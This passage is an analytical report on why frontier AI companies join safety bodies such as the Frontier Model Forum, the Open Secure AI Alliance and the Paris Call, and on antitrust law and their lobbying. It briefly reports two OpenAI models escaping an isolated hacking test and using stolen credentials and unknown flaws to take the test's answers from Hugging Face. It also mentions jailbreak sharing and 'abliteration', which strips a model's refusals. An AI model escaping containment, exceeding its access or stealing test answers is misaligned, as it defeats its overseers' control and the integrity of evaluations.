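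The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all tied to safety or security. If one member shares a way of phrasing requests that gets past its filters, another may test its own models for the same weakness, improve its own filters, or generate training examples that teach a model to refuse such requests. It may not use the information to improve its products in other ways. This restriction matters most for dangerous capabilities, because rivals who are warned that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws also learn how far ahead its maker is.

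What members have exchanged is harder to establish. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. By May 2026 it was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

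The FMF has not said how many warnings members sent, who sent them, or which flaws companies fixed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the FMF could publish a yearly total or the typical time from warning to fix without helping them. Either figure would help show whether all six companies contribute or some mostly receive warnings from others. Gal-Or and Ghose warned that members of such alliances may hold back their own information, and a voluntary agreement does nothing to prevent this.

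The exchange is also narrower than the founders described in 2023, when they gave the FMF a mandate to set up channels among companies, governments and others. Nearly three years later, only the six companies took part, though the FMF planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and was exploring how to include governments. In its May 2026 brief, the FMF also recommends that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report an incident to the authorities. The practical case is strong, because companies will warn competitors less often if each warning risks a penalty. But regulators could then be unaware of a serious weakness that all six companies know about.

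The plan to admit more companies is mildly reassuring about members' motives, because a company that valued the exchange mainly as an advantage over outsiders would want to keep them out. But a member could support the plan because it cares about public safety or simply because it wants more warnings.

### Copied models

The first report of members using the exchange against a particular threat, "adversarial" distillation, came in April 2026. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which can transfer much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers often distill their own models, but the practice is called adversarial when a competitor does it without permission, for example through large numbers of fake accounts. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate hearing that month that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies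 using distillation on American models (Toner, 2026).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) first reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, later confirmed part of this publicly. His *Written Testimony* (2026) to a House subcommittee on 4 June, which Just Security quotes, said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

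Members could share information about what an attack looks like, but they had not agreed on a joint response, such as all blocking the same accounts. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have suggested that companies could usefully share details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from and patterns in their behaviour. The copying apparently continued. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its Kimi K3.

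Stopping distillation protects the members' products, because a rival that can copy a model cheaply can undercut the company that paid to develop it. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

Copying models also affects the public. Chinese developers often release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and alter them. The original company's filters don't come with the copy, and a user can cheaply train away any remaining refusals. If the original model could help someone write malicious software, the copy may help anyone do so. Copying also gives criminals and foreign intelligence services such abilities sooner, which leaves less time to repair the systems they would attack.

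Protecting products seems to explain the cooperation better than protecting the public does. The companies were reportedly looking for breaches of their terms of service, which forbid copying a model's skill at writing marketing text as much as its knowledge of viruses. A programme designed for public safety would concentrate on the dangerous abilities and also cover American copiers, who pose the same danger if they release an unfiltered model. The members may care about the public danger as well, but their commercial interest is enough to explain everything they are known to have done.

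### Antitrust law and the exemption bill

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety counts for little in this comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous.

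For AI companies, the antitrust risk depends on what they want to do together. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably lawful, but agreeing to delay a new model by three months looks much more like limiting output, even if both companies want the time for testing.

Just Security argues that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. Before a researcher can call a counterpart at another company with a warning, company lawyers must study the facts, and by then the warning may be out of date. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion in advance, but this often takes months. In late 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Just Security's contributors are not neutral, since they helped draft a bill on the subject through the Law Reform Institute. They concede that competition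 and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced that bill on 23 July 2026, as the Office of Sen. Jim Banks announced that day. It is now before the Senate Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, or agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include theft or distillation by China and other named adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself dangerously.

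A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any joint delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop them if their plan was likely to make the risks worse overall. Because the notices would be exempt from public disclosure, outsiders could not check them, and filing one would do little for a company's reputation.

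Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions doesn't mention joint delays. The office also says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but in the bill's text that prohibition applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. An agreement to delay has to pass the test of exclusive purpose instead, which would probably rule out a disguised cartel but leave more for a court to decide.

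An earlier version gave officials more control. Representative Bob Latta's June proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Either could have removed the protection by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the government to persuade a court instead. It also covers agreements to delay, whereas the June text covered only exchanging information to coordinate a delay. Senators separately tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

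Google was the only FMF member among the supporters that Banks's office quoted. The others included AI safety groups and conservative think tanks, over which the industry has less obvious influence. But the Trump administration has been hostile to a broader exemption. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, the FTC's chairman said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that companies were asking for both regulation and an exemption, which together could protect them from new competitors. Law360's headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, refers to the same complaint.

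An exemption that let the leading developers agree to delays would be a poor way to exclude competitors on its own, because smaller rivals could catch up. Combined with rules that also hold those rivals back, it could let the leaders keep their positions while all spending less on competing, so it is reasonable to suspect companies that seek both. An exemption for security warnings is much less open to abuse, and it would also be available to small developers outside the FMF.

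Many antitrust specialists doubt that an exemption is necessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts published in November, most respondents opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies already have several lawful ways to cooperate. Just Security counters that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. It cites cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still had to pass a law the following year.

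Antitrust law is therefore a convenient but partial explanation for how little FMF members seem to do together. It can explain why they have not agreed to block the same accounts or delay a release, but not why the FMF publishes no totals for the warnings they exchange. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects companies to "lose the excuse for staying silent" if it passes. If they then shared no more than before, rivalry would be a more likely obstacle than antitrust law.

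## Which companies joined, refused or left

When a company joins one safety body but not another, the two decisions together are better evidence of its motives than either alone, because the bodies offer different benefits. For example, FMF members get private warnings, while companies that sign the EU's code of practice get easier dealings with a regulator.

The table shows where ten companies stood in early December 2026, according to the latest published lists. Z.ai is the Chinese example. In the Seoul commitments, made around a summit in South Korea in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and say which risks they would consider intolerable.

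| Company | FMF | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Founder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Founder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Founder | Yes | Yes | Founding partner | No | Yes |
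| Amazon | Since May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Since August 2026 | No | No |
| Meta | Since May 2024 | Yes | Refused | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Founding partner | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Leader | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All ten companies signed the Seoul commitments, including Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI, so the signatures don't show how the companies differ. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes that two Chinese companies made these commitments although China did not join the pledges that governments made at the summit.

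Anthropic and OpenAI have identical rows, even though Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Either the two companies now care about risk to a similar degree, or membership is too crude a measure to show the difference.

### Who joined the Frontier Model Forum, and when

The four founders announced the FMF on 26 July 2023, five days after they signed the first White House commitments alongside Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Amazon and Meta took another ten months to join the forum.

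Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The timing suggests that somebody wanted governments to notice. It could also reflect an attempt to forestall regulation, since California's Senate passed a bill on frontier AI safety on 21 May. Neither coincidence is strong evidence, because by 2024 there was a relevant summit or bill in most months. The members did not agree to exchange warnings until ten months later, so Amazon and Meta could at most have hoped for such an agreement when they joined.

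The Frontier Model Forum's announcements show no new member since. This is a little surprising if companies join mainly for information, because the March 2025 agreement made membership more valuable. SpaceXAI, Nvidia and Mistral have not joined, though all three have models that attackers might target.

Each may have had its own reason for staying out. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 and might not want to send it a list of his models' weaknesses. Mistral may find that the FMF's free publications meet most of its needs. Chinese developers would have trouble joining now that members use the exchange to detect Chinese copying. The FMF may also have rejected a company without the public knowing, because applications are private.

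No member has left, either. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, which made federal rules less likely for a time and gave any company that had joined only to hold off such rules less reason to stay. The founders stayed, even though by July 2026 they had been members for three years and the FMF's minimum funding commitment no longer clearly bound them. This is mild evidence that federal regulation was not their only motive. It is weaker evidence about state regulation, because new state laws continued to appear.

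### Two departures from the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. No legislature was then close to passing a general law on AI, but newspapers were full of warnings about killer robots and lost jobs, and the companies were competing for a small number of researchers. Protecting their reputations and recruiting researchers therefore explain the founding better than forestalling a law does, though a far-sighted company might have acted before a law was close.

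Baidu, the Chinese search company, became the first Chinese member in 2018 and left in 2020. *Wired* reported in June 2020 that Baidu had not renewed its membership and that the reason given was the cost. Baidu had revenue of about $15 billion in 2019 and could easily have paid, so if cost was the reason, it must have thought membership was worth almost nothing. Relations between the United States and China were also deteriorating, which would have made an American-led body less valuable to a Chinese company and perhaps made belonging to one politically riskier.

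Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society groups systematically. It had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because some of its members sold them.

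Access Now is a non-profit, so its resignation is evidence of how membership affected the companies, not of why they joined. The evidence is useful because the group had seen the Partnership from the inside and gave up its seat to report what it saw. But this is one group's judgement, and other non-profits stayed, as did the large American technology companies. If Access Now was right, the companies gave up little beyond the fee by staying, because the Partnership was not making them do anything they disliked.

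### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter matters only for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories. They include every FMF member except Meta, as well as much smaller firms such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, but no Chinese developers.

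Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Nvidia is not among the signatories. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some documentation requirements, so the code may be less useful to Nvidia than to a company selling a closed model.

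The law applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, but signing affects how the company shows that it complies. For companies that sign, the European Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it said it would not necessarily treat gaps soon after signing as a breach. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can withdraw its signature at any time.

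Signers also sit on a taskforce that works on how to apply the code consistently. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, chairs it. The Commission also shares proposed updates with signers. The code therefore lowers a company's compliance costs and gives it a chance to influence the rules. Those benefits are enough to explain most of the signatures without assuming that companies signed out of concern for the public.

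xAI's choice is more revealing because it picked one chapter. A company interested only in good publicity would have done better to sign all three. xAI had already promised in Seoul to write a safety framework, so the safety chapter probably asked little more of it, whereas the copyright chapter touched the data on which it trains its models. It seems to have weighed each chapter's cost separately. Meta had published a safety framework too, yet it turned down even the safety chapter and the legal convenience that came with it. Its objection was therefore probably to the EU's approach as a whole more than to the price of safety work.

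### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Dell among the founding partners. Eight days after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

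The alliance bases its main argument on the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says the model analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and helped contain the attack.

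On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were two of its own models. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Nvidia launched the alliance six days later. The timing is what one would expect if the companies were trying to protect their industry.

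The Open Secure AI Alliance openly sought to influence regulation as well as reassure people. NVIDIA used its launch statement to ask regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to warn that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would concentrate power in a few closed providers. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists helping to "shape guidance for policymakers and regulators" among the things members can do.

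Rules for frontier AI were already under discussion. Two weeks before the launch, Google DeepMind's chief executive had called for a new standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). An open-model company could reasonably have feared that the largest closed developers would write the standards. The breach may have prompted an alliance that its members had other reasons to want.

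The alliance's rapid growth suggests that joining was easy. Applicants enrol online, and the alliance says it is open to any company, researcher or government partner who wants to help. Because joining takes so little effort, it can't be a credible sign that a company is committed to safety.

Members contribute software, much of it useful. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes tools for checking the identity of AI agents, limiting what they can do and testing them for weaknesses. The contributions include Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a program may access, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates attacks on AI models so that their developers can find the flaws. But Amazon released Cedar in 2023 and Microsoft released PyRIT in early 2024, long before the alliance existed. Potoski and Prakash's test counts only what members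 would not have done anyway, so by that test these tools are not an effect of membership. Mistral released a new safety classifier, Shieldstral, on the day of the August announcement, but it often publishes models and might well have released this one without the alliance.

Most members buy or adapt AI models instead of building frontier ones, and many sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in open tools that work with their products. HPE (2026), for example, uses open-weight models in its own software security work and contributes to an open identity system for AI agents. For a company like this, membership is partly a way to find collaborators and customers.

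The alliance may in time offer information as well. A working group has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected and publish recommendations based on them. The FMF's exchange shares warnings among only six companies, so this one would reach many more defenders. But companies may report less candidly to it, because they have less to fear from telling five competitors about a flaw than from telling more than a hundred organisations, some of which sell security products and would readily publicise it.

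### Does a company's business model decide which body it joins?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three most prominent companies absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance, all sell access to closed models. In *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, Uko (2026) called the makers of closed models "conspicuously absent". One explanation is that companies join the body whose idea of safety suits what they sell.

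Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so they can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off abusive customers. That makes it natural for them to think of safety as control over access. Nvidia sells chips, and more companies need chips if any company can download and run a capable model, so Nvidia gains from the idea that safety comes from tools everyone can inspect. The Open Secure AI Alliance nearly says this when it argues that open models extend competition "beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services".

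In July 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that also works on AI security (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). So the closed developers were willing to work on this subject, and to do it with Nvidia. The 2026 alliance, which the closed developers did not join, added the claim that security depends on open models. However, the launches were two years apart, and by 2026 OpenAI would have been joining an alliance whose favourite example was an attack by OpenAI's own models.

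Microsoft helped found the FMF and was also a founding partner of the alliance, so it doesn't fit a simple division into open and closed companies. Its business explains this fairly well. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but it also rents out computers on which customers run open models and sells security software to users of both open and closed models, so it makes money whichever approach wins. Amazon, which joined the alliance a week after the launch, is in much the same position. It has invested in Anthropic, and its cloud business offers many developers' models.

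This suggests a better version of the hypothesis, that a company stays out of a body only if the body's idea of safety threatens the company's main source of income. Because the Microsoft and Amazon cases led to this version, they can't also be used to test it.

Whether a company releases its model weights explains membership of the alliance much better than membership of the FMF. Meta joined the FMF in May 2024, a month after it released the weights of its Llama 3 models. The FMF has no rule against open weights, and a company can want warnings about biological misuse whether or not its models are open. SpaceXAI has stayed out of the FMF even though it keeps the weights of its best models closed.

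Meta did more than any other company to popularise open-weight models in the West, but it is not in the alliance. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly, so by 2026 the company had less to gain from a campaign for open models. Z.ai is a clearer exception, because it publishes the model that rescued Hugging Face and is still not among the alliance's listed partners. Nationality mattered more than openness in its case, either because an alliance that appeals to "the United States and its partners" did not want a Chinese developer or because Z.ai did not want to join.

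SpaceXAI is a founding partner although its best models are closed. It has released the code of its Grok Build programming agent and says it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. If it publishes them, its membership will fit the hypothesis well. Otherwise, it will look more like a company that joined for publicity or because it buys so many Nvidia chips.

Ties to Nvidia could explain some of the other memberships too. Mistral was already developing an open model with Nvidia, through a coalition described in *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* (Tom's Hardware), and may have joined its partner's new alliance out of courtesy. But dependence on Nvidia can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and OpenAI are among Nvidia's biggest customers and didn't join.

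With so few companies, the apparent pattern could easily be chance, and its strength depends on which companies count as closed developers. Excluding Nvidia, which led the alliance, four of the other nine companies in the table joined. If those four had been picked at random, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all have been left out about 12% of the time. If Meta now counts as a closed developer too, all four would have been left out only 4% of the time. If the fourth closed developer is SpaceXAI instead of Meta, one of the four is in the alliance, and random picks would leave out at least three of them 36% of the time.

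The companies' choices are not independent either, since Microsoft part-owns OpenAI and several members do business with each other. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends less on how many companies fit it than on how plausible the explanation is for each one. It is very plausible for Nvidia and reasonably plausible for the three closed developers that stayed out.

Even a perfect match between business models and memberships would not show that the companies are cynical. A company that sincerely believes in publishing weights, or in withholding them, will join the same body as one that takes that position for profit. Anthropic, for example, may have chosen a closed business because it believes that publishing powerful weights is dangerous. There are also real arguments on both sides. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would not refuse them, and criminals can strip the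 safeguards from a model once they have its weights.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security tested the hypothesis again in November 2026. President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signing that day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary took part. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

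Open and closed developers signed the same text, so the division over the Nvidia-led alliance did not carry over. The wording made it easier for both groups to sign. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This promise doesn't require a company that publishes a model's weights to switch off other people's copies, which it can't do. The signatories also acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", altering a model's internals so that it stops refusing requests. In the same clause, they referred to preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

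CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the declaration as too weak, and the text supports that criticism. It sets no common limit on acceptable risk, no deadline for the developers' promises and no penalty for breaking them. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The firmest promise is strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in countries without such standards. Other safety groups were more favourable. LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the French group SaferAI both signed.

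The pledge asks so little that signing it is weak evidence of concern about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic received some good publicity and the goodwill of several governments, and gave up very little. Google and Meta's refusal is harder to explain, because they could have had the same publicity by giving up equally little.

Google and Meta may have expected some disadvantage from signing the Paris Call that the text doesn't mention. Two months earlier, both had signed the Joint Commitment in Washington in front of President Trump, whose government did not sign in Paris. Meta has now turned down the EU's code as well. Google did sign the code, which makes dealing with a regulator easier, whereas signing the Paris Call has no such benefit. Both companies' choices are consistent with signing when a government with power over them is likely to reward it. But Google's lawyers may simply have disliked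 the promise of strict compliance with whatever standards national authorities adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a great deal to lose in Washington, and they signed the Paris Call.

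## What companies said and asked of governments

Frontier AI companies often tell governments that they want regulation, and often oppose the rules that governments then propose. Their requests in each case are the best available test of the claim that they join safety bodies to forestall a law. The claim is true only if a costly law was likely, the companies expected joint action to stop, delay or soften it, and they joined for that reason.

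### Was a costly law likely?

| Date | What companies did together | Rules under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Signed the first White House commitments and founded the FMF | The European Parliament had voted in June for duties on makers of large general-purpose models, and US senators were discussing a licensing agency |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta joined the FMF, and companies signed the Seoul commitments | EU governments gave the AI Act final approval, and California's Senate passed a strict bill, SB 1047 |
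| March 2025 | FMF members agreed to exchange warnings | President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order, and no federal bill on frontier models was close to passing |
| July and August 2025 | Most FMF members signed the EU's code of practice | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August |
| September 2026 | Three companies planned SAFA, and six signed the Joint Commitment | Congress had several proposals before it, with little chance of passing one that year |

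The founding of the FMF fits the claim best. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and senators of both parties seemed receptive. The European Parliament's vote made binding rules in Europe very likely. But a forum of American companies could hardly expect to stop a European law that had been in preparation for more than two years, and could at most influence what the law required.

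The March 2025 agreement is hard to explain as a response to the threat of federal regulation, because that threat was then about as low as it had been since the FMF began. The members had started work on the agreement well before then, but they could have dropped it once the federal government lost interest in regulating them.

September 2026 is harder to interpret. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the odds of any federal AI law by the end of the year as slim. The House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and Trump had just dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". But companies plan further ahead than one session of Congress. Three days after the signing of the Joint Commitment, Ashley Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) reported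 that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was also a year old by then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance around the world.

A company can have good reason to try to forestall a law even if the law is unlikely to pass. If the law would cost the company $2 billion and has a one in twenty chance of passing, the expected cost is $100 million, which is probably far more than the company spends on the FMF. So the dates can't rule out forestalling as a motive, and what the companies asked governments for is better evidence.

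### What companies asked for on particular laws

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, as *TIME* revealed the following June. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Microsoft and Google had also argued that those duties should fall mainly on businesses that put a model to a risky use. So when Altman asked the Senate for licences, his company had already tried to lighten a law that was much closer to passing. A company can consistently want licences for the most dangerous models and light rules for GPT-3. But the change in Europe would save OpenAI money, while calling for licences cost it nothing at the time.

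The most open attempt to replace a law with self-regulation came from outside the FMF. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding duties. Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment. The EU kept the binding duties but exempted many open models from some of them. Mistral had not joined the FMF, so a company can evidently try to forestall a law without an industry forum.

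California's SB 1047 divided the FMF's members. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters opposing it. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Among other changes, it asked that the state not penalise companies unless harm had occurred or was imminent. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it that September.

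SB 53, which he signed a year later, is much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI instead suggested, in an August 2025 letter to the governor, that California treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, so under its proposal that voluntary agreement would have replaced a legal duty.

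That letter comes about as close as any published document to showing a company using voluntary cooperation to avoid a law, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about safety consortia. The EU code is tied to a binding law, so OpenAI was partly asking for one set of rules instead of several. The voluntary cooperation it offered was also an agreement with a government agency, not its membership of the FMF.

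OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange that March in its submission on the national AI Action Plan. Companies would enter a voluntary partnership with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. Google's submission also asked for federal preemption of state laws. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for a ten-year ban on state AI rules, with no rules to replace them. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

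Federal lobbying filings show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but they don't have to state its position, so a company asking for stricter rules and one trying to block them can file nearly identical forms. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. The increases suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thought FMF membership was a substitute for lobbying.

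Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belong to the FMF, but membership is a poor guide to how a company behaves when legislators write a bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political committee that opposes many state AI rules and campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, though OpenAI itself expressed support for that law. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which support candidates opposed to strict state rules.

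### Hassabis's proposal and the order that stalled

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI in place of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokers under a federal regulator. The body would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

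Companies faced only a weak federal check at the time. The June executive order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Constantin reported in early September that the White House had later considered two designs for a regulator, both industry-run (*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, 2026).

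Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected even to this plan, though accounts differ about what he told the president. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing a White House official who spoke to *Business Insider*, describes a phone call Trump made to him in the week of 17 August. In that account, Zuckerberg didn't ask Trump to scrap the plan, but argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. Hadas Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. In both accounts he was trying to forestall regulation, but the first, in which he tried to soften the regulator rather than prevent it, leaves open the possibility that he wanted to help run it.

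The draft executive order then stalled. The Information's reporting is behind a paywall, and two summaries of it differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In a Chinese summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that it stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

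This sequence fits poorly with the argument that the companies wanted to forestall regulation. The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to self-regulation after the government wouldn't provide it. A company trying to keep the government out would have started with self-regulation. Their preference for oversight may still have been partly defensive, because a body that the industry funds and helps to run would restrict them far less than an agency that can refuse a licence. By supporting such a body in 2026, they could hope to make stricter regulation less likely in 2027.

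### The plan for SAFA

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the companies had been working together for several weeks, and said they needed no antitrust waiver to do so. The talks therefore probably began in August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and while the White House was still considering a regulator, either of which would have been reason enough to talk.

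According to people who spoke to The Information, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group reportedly hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests models, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to run increasingly complex tests.

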